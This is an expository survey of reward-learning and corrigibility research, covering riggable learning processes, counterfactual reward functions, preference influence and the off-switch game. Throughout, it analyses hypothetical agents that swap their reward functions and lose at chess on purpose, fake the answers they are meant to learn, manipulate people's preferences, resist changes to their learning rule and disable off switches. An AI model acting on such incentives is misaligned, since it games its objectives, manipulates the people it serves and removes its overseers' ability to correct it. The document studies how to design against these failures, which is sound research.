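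With independent answers, the process is unriggable, because the expected reward function is (R_bank + R_doc)/2 whichever parent the child asks. But it is not uninfluenceable. To see why, assume that some rule η does assign the right career in each environment, and consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor":

1. Suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker". The father's answer is still an even chance, so two environments remain equally likely. The child is now certain of R_bank. The average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both equal 1, so η must assign R_bank in both environments, including the one where the parents disagree.
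2. Suppose instead that the child asks the father and hears "doctor". By the same reasoning, η must assign R_doc in the environment where the parents disagree.

No rule can do both. When the parents disagree, there is no fact about the right career until the child decides whom to ask.

### Losing at chess on purpose

The child with independent parents has nothing to gain from this freedom in the one-step example, but an agent in a longer task may gain a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its side and its reward function. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

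Each reward function has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps will play white when it is rewarded if black wins, and vice versa. Against an equally strong opponent, and ignoring draws, it can expect a reward of about 0.5 by playing normally and nearly 1 by swapping, because losing deliberately is much easier than winning. The agent therefore swaps and tries to lose, which is the opposite of what the designers intended.

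This does not show up in the average, which combines heads with tails. If the coin lands heads, swapping changes the agent's reward function from white's to black's, and if it lands tails, swapping does the opposite. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's comparison of the two models, suggested an analogy with average and individual effects in statistics. A drug that cures half of the patients and harms the other half equally has no effect on average, but it affects every patient.

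An unriggable process can also lead an agent to fake its learning. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm its reward function or choose one at random. Each function is equally likely either way, so a learning process that accepts either method is unriggable. In the cake example, the agent gains 0.5 by settling the question. If waiting for the programmers reduced that gain by 0.1, the agent would do better to toss a coin and treat the result as their answer.

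### What Theorem 4 guarantees

Despite these cases, unriggable processes have a close mathematical relation to uninfluenceable ones. By Theorem 4 of the 2020 paper, for every unriggable process ρ there is an uninfluenceable process ρ′, possibly with a larger set of environments and a different prior, such that:

- each observation is as likely as before, after every history and action;
- the expected reward function is the same as before, after every history.

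This may seem to contradict the proof about the independent parents. But ρ′ only has to match ρ on average, and it may use different reward functions to do so. Armstrong and colleagues give this construction:

| Answers the parents would give | Reward function under ρ′ | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 3/2 R_bank − 1/2 R_doc | 14.5 |
| One "banker", one "doctor" | 1/2 R_bank + 1/2 R_doc | 5.5 |
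| Both "doctor" | 3/2 R_doc − 1/2 R_bank | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first two functions in the table is R_bank, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10. The child's expected reward function is therefore the same as before, but it now comes from a fact about the world.

The construction sometimes needs impossible environments. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child chooses a parent, and the child then sees both answers. The child now knows the whole environment, so the averaging above no longer works. The proof adds twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. These cancel one another out, so the child still expects to observe the same things.

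Theorem 4 offers limited protection. Two processes with the same expected reward function after every history have the same optimal policies. The chess agent's process also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and swapping is still optimal under it. An uninfluenceable process stops the agent from changing the reward function, but the designers still have to choose the right η.

In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong gives a more natural equivalent of the parents example. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child chooses a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and answers with its own opinion. The child hears "banker" and "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, but there is now a single fact to discover, the ghost's opinion.

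The two stories differ once the child gets more information. If the child finds its mother's diary, and this raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 3/4, asking her is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75. Asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. The ghost's diary would change the child's expectations of both parents equally, so that process would stay unriggable. A process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable therefore depends on a coincidence between probabilities, which new information will usually break.

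### Giving up reward under every function

An agent with a riggable learning process may accept a loss that no reward function would justify. Armstrong and colleagues show this by adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother in the case where she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The penalty applies whichever reward function the child learns.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
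| Scored by R_bank | 9 | 10 |
| Scored by R_doc | 0 | 1 |
| Function the child will learn | R_bank | R_doc |
| Reward the child expects | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father earns the child 1 more reward than asking the mother under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because it compares a reward of 9 under one function with a reward of 1 under the other. It would ask her as long as the penalty for doing so was below 9. In a gridworld version of the example, the agent also takes a detour to receive an answer it can already predict.

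In the paper's terms, the policy of asking the mother "sacrifices reward with certainty" to the policy of asking the father. This means every possible outcome of asking the mother scores lower than every possible outcome of asking the father, under every reward function the process could select.

Proposition 6 rules this out for unriggable processes: a policy that maximises V never sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy. To prove this, suppose an optimal policy did so. For each reward function, choose a threshold above everything the optimal policy could earn and below everything the other policy could earn. Since the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected reward function, and so to the same average threshold. The optimal policy's value is then below this average and the other policy's value is above it, so the first policy can't be optimal. The chess agent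 is consistent with this result, because swapping doesn't make every outcome worse under both functions.

Theorem 7 covers the riggable case. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, in a way that preserves weighted averages, and leaves the learning rule otherwise unchanged. The proof finds the last point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. It then replaces these functions so that they pay the following amounts:

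| | After a | After a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for R₁ | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement for R₂ | −1 | 0 |

If the agent chooses a, it expects the replacement for R₁ and a reward of 1, while if it chooses a′, it expects the replacement for R₂ and a reward of 0. The agent chooses a, although a′ gives 1 more reward under either function.

The theorem doesn't imply that every agent with a riggable process will behave this badly. In the original parent example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. But the fault is in the learning rule, so designers who test it with one set of rewards may miss a problem that appears when the rewards change.

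### Making a process unriggable

Since unriggability is an algebraic property, designers can impose it by algebra. Armstrong and colleagues describe a method that starts from a default policy and adds a correction to the reward functions, so that no action changes their expected value. Suppose action a leads to R, while action a′ lets a coin choose between R and R′. If a is the default, the expected function should always be R. After a′ it is (R + R′)/2, so the method adds (R − R′)/2 to whichever function the coin selects. The results are

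R becomes 3/2 R − 1/2 R′;

R′ becomes 1/2 R + 1/2 R′.

The average is again R, as required. But an agent with the function 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ gains when R′ falls, even though the designers wanted it to pursue R or R′. The rule of thumb against putting negative signs in front of utility functions applies here too.

Armstrong also considered a compromise with indifference, in which a compensating reward makes every answer equally valuable to the agent. In the cake example, the designers could add 2 to the agent's total whenever cakes are right. Hearing either answer would then be worth 3, while staying uncertain would be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so the agent would still have reason to ask, even if it could predict the answer. But it could also get 3 by tossing a coin, if its learning rule counted the toss as an answer. Armstrong reported that the approach seemed to have many problems and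 that he had not got it to work properly.

The 2020 paper proposes a counterfactual fix in which the agent learns from what people would have said if it had followed a default policy. This makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers must choose the default policy.

### Learning rules that people can change

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a serious problem for corrigibility, which is supposed to let people fix mistakes they didn't foresee.

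Suppose the child follows the fixed rule that the mother's answer decides. She says "banker", and the child expects a reward of 10. The parents then realise that she misunderstood the question and that the child should listen to the father, who says "doctor". If the rule doesn't allow for this correction, the child goes into banking however clearly the parents explain their mistake. If the parents can change the rule, the reward function the child finally learns depends on whether they do. A child who can influence that decision gains 9 by preventing the change.

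An uninfluenceable learning process removes the agent's incentive to manipulate people only if those people give up the power to revise the process. Soares and colleagues worried about this in agents that are uncertain about their rewards. The designers have to settle many details in advance, including what the words mean. For example, a rule about asking a parent must specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, or the agent might satisfy it with a recording of the mother's voice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

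One might object that a sensible agent would treat what people say as evidence about the right reward function, not as what makes it right. A commenter on Armstrong's contrast with indifference made this point about an agent that learns morality from button presses. The agent would press the buttons itself if it thought the presses were identical to morality, but not if it understood that they can have several causes.

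An uninfluenceable process like this would remove the incentive, but the designers still have to tell the agent how people's words and actions depend on what they want. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong describes a person who keeps ordering the same dish at a restaurant. This is normally evidence that the person likes the dish, but it is much weaker evidence if the person owes money to the owner, who is a mobster. Armstrong also warns that a rule can look like ordinary learning from evidence and still be riggable. For example, an agent might start out thinking cake and death equally likely to be its correct goal, and update on whatever the programmer says. If it treats the programmer's words as the answer no matter how it got them, it can gain by getting the programmer to give the easier answer.

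### When the agent changes what people want

Even an agent that never misreads or falsifies the evidence may be able to change the preferences it is learning about. Armstrong considers a person who would refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but would ask for more after receiving some. An agent that assumes people always know what they want needs a reward function that fits both facts. One such function treats heroin as bad for people who are asked first and good for people who receive it without being asked. Under that function, the best plan is to give the person heroin without asking.

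Forbidding all influence would be too strict. Armstrong's other example is a person who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people wouldn't mind an agent gently arguing for strawberries, but they would object to it forcing heroin on someone. Armstrong thinks designers have to build this distinction into the learning rule, because a very capable agent might see little difference between arguing and forcing.

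*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem without any uncertainty about what people want. In its model, a person's cognitive state θ determines how they evaluate events, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The agent's designers know the reward function for each θ and how each action affects θ, but they still have to decide which reward function should score each step.

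In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If the system scores each step with the preferences Bob has at that step, three exposures give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any task longer than two steps, the optimal policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The system gains by making Bob easier to satisfy, even though it is right about what he wants at every step.

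Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | What scores the agent's behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each step | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Their preferences at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Their preferences at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
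| Natural shifts | The preferences they would have had without the agent | Gives up on improving their preferences further, and may still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Their preferences at each step, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | Their present preferences, one step ahead | Allows quick forms of influence and reduces performance |
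| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to know which set that is |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The initial-reward objective resembles that of a current-reward agent, and Carroll and colleagues list work by Everitt and colleagues under it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system with this objective learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy material. If he recovers by chance, it will draw him back in against his new wishes. Regular retraining may not help, because once Bob has been influenced, he will confirm that he wants more.

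Scoring with a person's initial preferences doesn't even stop the agent from changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An agent that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every step at −10.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon, as in the myopic designs, has mixed effects. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, an agent scored by the person's real-time preferences will always influence those preferences if its horizon is long enough, provided that the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it. A short horizon can remove this incentive, because the agent has no time to benefit from the change. But a recommender system that looks only one step ahead may favour clickbait, which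 gets a click now but later loses the user's trust, a loss that a system with a longer horizon could take into account.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Every reward function that the person could come to have must rate the agent's policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

E[R_θ; policy] ≥ E[R_θ; inaction], for every reachable θ.

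Among the policies that pass this test, the agent chooses one that no other passing policy can beat under one θ without doing worse under another. With Bob, only inaction passes, because his original preferences count against every exposure. Only inaction would also pass if the same numbers described a person who hated strawberries at first and then loved them. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story but not the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so the formal model alone may not determine which changes an agent should be allowed to cause.

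## Counterfactual reward functions: what people would have asked for

An agent that learns its reward function from people can gain by steering what they tell it. Designers can remove this gain by having the agent learn what people would have told it if it had behaved in some fixed way. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with three instructions that designers could give a new agent:

- Maximise the reward function that somebody put in this envelope an hour ago.
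- Maximise the reward function that somebody will put in this envelope in an hour's time.
- Maximise the reward function that somebody would have put in this envelope in an hour's time if we had not switched you on.

The agent can rig the instruction about the coming hour by writing an easy reward function and putting it in the envelope itself. It can't rig the other two, because it has no influence over what somebody wrote an hour ago or what people would have written in its absence. It could still put its own note in the envelope, but the note would be no evidence of what people would have written.

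A counterfactual reward function is the one people would have supplied if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the envelope example, the default policy is to stay switched off. Everitt and Hutter mention two similar proposals in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). Bostrom suggested hiding the agent's goal in an envelope that the agent can't open, so that it has to work out what is inside. Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents choose the action that a person would approve of after thinking about it for a long time, although probably nobody will do that thinking. Another related proposal is Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

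### From a default policy to a learning process

The construction starts with any reward-learning process ρ, however riggable, and a default policy π. For each environment μ, the agent works out which histories h′ the default policy would produce and which reward functions ρ would select after them:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h′ P(h′ | π, μ) × P(R | h′, ρ).

The result, η_π, assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, which is what an uninfluenceable process requires. The agent uses its real history h only to judge which environment it is in:

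P(R | h, ρ_π) = Σ_μ P(R | η_π, μ) × P(μ | h).

The first formula doesn't include the policy the agent actually follows. The agent's actions don't change which environment it is in, or which reward functions the default policy would have led to there. The new process ρ_π is therefore uninfluenceable, whatever was wrong with ρ.

For the child who asks a parent about a career, the construction gives these results under three possible default policies:

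| Answers the parents would give | Default: ask the mother | Default: ask the father | Default: toss a coin to choose a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | R_bank | R_bank | R_bank |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | R_bank | R_doc | Either, with probability 1/2 |
| Mother "doctor", father "banker" | R_doc | R_bank | Either, with probability 1/2 |
| Both "doctor" | R_doc | R_doc | R_doc |

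When the child knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it accepted a penalty of 1 to ask the mother. If asking the mother is the default policy, the child already knows that R_bank is right. Asking her is then worth 9 and asking the father is worth 10, so the child asks the father, ignores his answer and goes into banking.

The construction also deals with the agent that swapped its reward functions and then lost at chess on purpose. If the default policy is not to swap and the coin lands heads, the agent gets its reward when white wins, whether or not it swaps. It is playing white, so it has to try to win.

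### A default policy for the concert robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same idea to single events and call it the policy counterfactual. Suppose the reward depends on an event X that the agent can influence. The designers replace X with Y, "X would have happened if the agent had followed the default policy π₀". After a history h, the probability of Y is

P(Y | h) = Σ_s P(s | h) × P(X | s, π₀),

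where s ranges over the possible initial states of the world. The agent can learn about the initial state but can't change it, so Y is unriggable.

In the concert example, X is "this customer has a wristband", and the default policy is to ask everyone for identification. Under that policy, every adult would get a wristband and no minor would, so Y is true exactly when the customer is an adult. At the bar, the robot now gains 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor.

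Giving wristbands only to people who look adult is then worth 1/6 per person over the whole evening, and giving them to everyone is worth 49/300, which is 1/300 less. The extra wristbands lead to more fines and bring in nothing at the bar, because a wristband doesn't change a person's age.

The default policy would be a bad way to run the venue, with an expected total reward of −1 per person. The robot loses 1 unit of reward each time it asks for identification, and in the formal model a robot that "asks for identification" at the bar hands out drinks at random. But the robot never has to follow this policy; it only has to work out who would have had a wristband if it had.

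### Predicting a correction instead of waiting for it

Everitt and colleagues build a similar agent for reward functions that people update over time. Its causal influence diagram is a "twin network", which contains most nodes twice. One copy represents what actually happens, and the other represents what would have happened under a default policy, π_safe. The agent maximises

R(S₁; Θ̃₁) + R(S₂; Θ̃₂) + … + R(S_m; Θ̃_m),

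where S_t is the actual state and Θ̃_t is the reward function that would have been in place at time t under π_safe. The agent's actions affect the states, but no path leads from them to the counterfactual reward functions.

According to Claim 5, if the reward functions are private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for its implemented reward function is to make it more informative about its counterfactual counterpart. For example, the agent may have reason to let a user answer freely, because an answer it had pushed for would be poor evidence of what the user would otherwise have said.

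Suppose the agent on the rocks-and-diamonds board has explored enough to know how the user makes corrections, and that π_safe goes to the user's tile and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would have changed the reward function to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Unlike the TI-ignoring agent, it would do so even if the user stood in a far corner, and it wouldn't need to visit the user.

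The ten-step task shows why this agent doesn't block updates. Suppose the designers would also have installed the update under the default policy, and the new function gives 0.5 per step. The agent scores the last nine steps with the new function whether or not it blocks the real update. Allowing the update gives it a total of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and blocking gives 0 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Unlike the standard agent, this agent can't earn 9 by keeping the old function.

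A counterfactual agent can also act on a correction before anyone makes it. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but whose reward function doesn't yet reflect this. A TI-ignoring agent would carry on with a plan to steal until somebody corrected it. A counterfactual agent would drop the plan at the start if people would have ruled out stealing under the default policy.

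### The parents on a small board

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a board four squares wide and three high. The father is at the west end of the middle row and the mother at the east end. The agent starts next to the father and two squares from the mother. Some money is directly north of its starting square, and a stethoscope is directly south. Reaching the money earns 10 under R_bank, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under R_doc, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both.

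The first parent the agent visits tells it which function is right. If it visits neither, it considers both functions equally likely. The standard agent uses this learning process unchanged. The counterfactual agent's default policy is "go east three times", which would take it to the mother and then into the wall, ending the episode. For this agent, the right reward function is therefore the one the mother would name.

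Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The rewards below are for the best policies the agents learned, scored by the function the mother would name.

| What the agent can expect the parents to say | Standard agent | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
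| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent even chance | Asks the father and does as he says | 2.45 | Asks the mother and does as she says | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 |

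Even when the mother is sure to say "banker", the standard agent takes four extra moves to go and hear it, because its learning process only counts an answer it has received.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them. As long as it stays evenly divided between the two reward functions, it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, which is more than the reward it could get as a doctor. But the correct reward function is R_doc, under which the money is worth nothing.

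When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and it expects to earn 5.2. It earns an average of 5.2 when the parents agree but −0.3 when they disagree, so its overall average is 2.45.

This last comparison depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the counterfactual process is correct by definition, since they judged both agents by it. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would earn 5.2, and the agent that listens to the mother would earn only 2.25. The results for the first two set-ups don't depend on the choice of parent. The detour wastes 0.4 under either function, and when both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent goes against both. The experiment shows that the construction stops an agent from asking pointless questions and from avoiding useful ones, but it can't show that the designers picked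 the right default policy.

### Choosing the default policy

A default of staying switched off or doing nothing can give the wrong reward function, even though it may seem the safest choice. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, an agent that did nothing would never reach the user's tile, so the user would never correct the initial function. A counterfactual agent with this default would therefore gather rocks. Similarly, an envelope that people would have filled if they had not switched the agent on might be empty or contain a reminder to switch it on.

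Everitt and Hutter raise this as a general concern. The agent can't get the information it lacks by asking, because its reward function depends on what people would have said under the default policy. It can get the information only if that policy would have led to a situation where people supplied it. For example, a domestic robot whose default is to stay in its dock would never have put a wool jumper in the dryer, so nobody would have told it how to treat wool.

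Everitt and colleagues suggest that π_safe, the policy the agent simulates, could seek knowledge or act at random. Either would produce more varied feedback, but might also affect what people say. A policy that pursued information without restraint might pester or frighten them. This would happen only in simulation, but the agent would still adopt the reward function that frightened people would have given it. Everitt and colleagues therefore want π_safe to influence people's updates as little as possible, so that the updates reflect what a user wants rather than the effects of manipulation. Designers have to balance this against the need to draw out enough information.

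### Real corrections that may not count

The agent treats an actual correction as evidence of what people would have said under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may ignore a correction people wouldn't have made under that policy.

Suppose the owner of the domestic robot sees it carrying the jumper to the dryer and changes the robot's reward function to forbid this. If the robot had stayed in its dock, the owner would have had no reason to make the change. The robot doesn't resist the correction, but it has no reason to follow it either, so it puts the jumper in the dryer.

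This is a serious weakness in a design meant to make agents correctable. People often correct an agent because of something it has just done, and those corrections are the least likely to occur under a harmless default policy. Likewise, if people press a stop button only when the agent is doing something alarming, they would never have pressed it under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this limit of the policy counterfactual and offer their causal counterfactual for such cases.

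### Whether the agent can learn the counterfactual

The agent must also estimate what would have happened under a policy it didn't follow. In the experiments with the parents, it knew the relevant probabilities from the start, and the concert robot has a correct model of its world. A real agent would have to learn such a model from data, and even unlimited data may not be enough.

Suppose that many households each try a robot for one day. The designers leave it switched off in half of them, chosen at random, and ask everyone at the end of the day whether it should tidy or cook. In both groups, half of the people answer "tidy". This result fits two explanations:

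- People give the same answer whether or not the robot is on.
- The robot's presence leads everyone to give the opposite of the answer they would otherwise have given.

In one household where the robot was on, the owner said "tidy". Under the first explanation, the owner would also have said "tidy" if the robot had been off, but under the second, "cook". Data from more households doesn't help distinguish the explanations, because nobody can observe the same household on the same day with the robot both on and off.

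*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) discusses this problem in a more general setting. Each agent maximises only the effects of its actions that don't pass through certain variables, such as a user's preferences. It scores each action as if those variables took the values they would have had under a default action. Counterfactual reward functions are a special case. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single time step. An agent that plans further ahead therefore has to rely on assumptions about how the world works.

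Everitt and colleagues state that their agent needs the causal mechanisms that produce people's updates to be learnable, stable, and the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The last condition may fail if the agent has made the user angry or dependent.

If the assumptions hold, the method has an advantage over inferring the intended reward function directly. Nobody observes the intended function, so direct inference requires the designers to specify how people's behaviour depends on it. The counterfactual agent has to predict updates, which it can learn to do by observing real ones. The advantage is smaller in the paper's pseudocode because it still needs a prior over what people want. It first infers a probable intended function, then simulates the updates that would follow from it under π_safe.

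The method also requires more computation, because for every plan the agent has to simulate both the plan's outcome and what people would have said under the default policy. Everitt and Hutter note that, in principle, it also has to retrain its reward predictor on the simulated feedback at every step.

### What the agent may still do to people

Under Claim 5, the agent still has an incentive to gather information, and it may do so by unacceptable means. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates a user about their preferences. In the envelope example, the agent might search a person's home for notes about what they had planned to write. Both actions could help the agent predict the counterfactual reward function without changing it.

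An agent with no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect, as Farquhar and colleagues stress. Their approach is therefore safe only if the variable the agent has no incentive to influence is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be fairly stable, but say that proving a system stable remains an open problem. They add that several earlier methods needed the same assumption and did not acknowledge it.

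For example, a news recommender that serves the preferences its readers would have had without it gains nothing by making those readers more extreme. But if the articles it recommends happen to have that effect, it has no reason to stop. It will also keep serving the old preferences after the readers' real ones have changed.

### Letting people change the learning process

A counterfactual reward function depends on a default policy and a learning process, and the designers may get either wrong. Everitt and Hutter see an advantage in the agent's objective staying the same over time, which lets designers make the agent TI-considering. But like other TI-considering agents, it may then resist its designers. If they had chosen "do nothing" as the default on the rocks-and-diamonds board, the agent would have reason to stop them from replacing that default, because the replacement would lead it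 to gather fewer rocks.

Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. The agent still plans for the reward functions it expects from its current process, but it plans as if that process will never change. If the process causes problems, people can replace it with one that always returns the implemented reward function. The agent then becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring agent and follows whatever function they install.

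The child whose rule was to follow the mother's answer could gain 9 by stopping the parents from changing that rule. With the combined design, the child plans as if the rule will last, so it sees no gain in preventing the change. When the parents tell it to listen to the father instead, it does. But because it never planned for the change, it may already have spent a year preparing for a career in banking.

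Everitt and colleagues outline this design but don't make a formal claim about it or test it. The agent would share the TI-ignoring agent's weaknesses with respect to the learning process. Designers would also have to specify which messages count as changes to that process. If the owner of the domestic robot says "from now on, do what my daughter tells you", the robot could treat this as a new rule for learning its reward function. It could also treat it as more feedback, and then ignore it because the owner wouldn't have said it to a robot that stayed in its dock.

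## Uncertainty about the reward as a reason to defer

A counterfactual agent can ignore a correction that people wouldn't have made under its default policy. An agent that treats people's actual behaviour as evidence about the intended reward function doesn't have that reason to ignore it. If the owner of the domestic robot stops it on the way to the dryer, the robot gets evidence that the owner doesn't want wool put in the dryer. Such an agent may even have a reason to let people switch it off, because it can learn from their decision to do so.

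### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this idea to one decision by a robot and one by a human. The robot is trying to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know the utility U of the action it is considering. The human does know it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. This yields U.
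- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty as an opening move by Nature, which makes the action good with probability p and bad with probability 1 − p. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

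0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

A perfectly rational human allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot therefore waits. In general, waiting for a rational human yields the larger of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. The robot's best alternative is to act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off otherwise. The gain from deferring is

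E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from deferring is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, and they compare this result to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. In the example, the gain is 6, the expected loss that the human prevents (0.3 × 20).

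Besides uncertainty, this result requires that the robot can learn more about its reward function and that the human's choice depends on U. An agent in a Markov decision process that can't learn anything more about its reward function might as well replace all the candidates with their average, and will then behave like any other agent with a known reward function. If the human tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth half of 1, and the robot would do better to act. It would also have every reason to guard against a random press, just as it would against a lightning strike.

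### Overseers who make mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This beats acting at once, which is worth 1, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. The robot is so unsure that it does better by deferring even to an overseer who is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

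More generally, let the action be worth g with probability p and −b with probability 1 − p, and suppose that the robot would act if it had to decide alone. It defers as long as

e < (1 − p)b / (pg + (1 − p)b).

The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Highest error rate the robot tolerates |
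|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent confident that an action is good overrules an overseer who errs more than about one time in fifty. If it is certain that the action is good, it defers only to an overseer who never errs. This is a case of Corollary 1 in the off-switch paper: waiting is optimal for a robot that is certain of U if and only if the human is rational.

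An equal error rate for good and bad actions is a crude model of people, who tend to get important decisions right more often than trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The human chooses almost perfectly when β is near 0 and almost at random when β is very large. With β = 10, the human blocks a good action worth 10 in 27 per cent of cases and allows a bad one worth −20 in 12 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 4.4 to the robot that is 70 per cent sure the action is good, so it still defers. The robot that is 99 per cent sure acts, because acting is worth 9.7 to it and waiting is worth 7.2.

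If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives the gain from waiting as

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

A correction here is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain from corrections not being random. It depends on the robot's uncertainty, σ², and on the slope π′, which measures how much more readily the human allows an action as the action gets better. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were random.

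In some cases this balance rightly favours the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has very little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has very little idea, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Making a robot less confident than its evidence warrants can keep it deferential, but can also reduce the value it produces. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The evidence supports 99 per cent confidence that the action is good, but the designers hold the robot's confidence at 70 per cent, and the overseer errs one time in ten. The robot waits for the overseer and produces 8.89 on average, when acting would have produced 9.7. In calculations with normally distributed utilities, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the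 most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Inflating the uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Learning the intended reward directly

The off-switch game is a very small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework that Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others introduced in 2016. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. In CIRL, a human and a robot play a game in which they share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot learns about it from the human's actions and acts on what it has learned while the game continues. In the off-switch game, pressing the switch is one of the human actions the robot can learn from.

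Everitt and colleagues call this general approach direct learning. In their causal influence diagram, a hidden node, the intended reward function Θ\*, determines the rewards, and the diagram has no implemented reward function that anyone could rewrite. The agent observes data from the user, D_t, such as instructions, demonstrations and corrections. In Claim 4, they state that under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for these data is to make them more informative about Θ\*.

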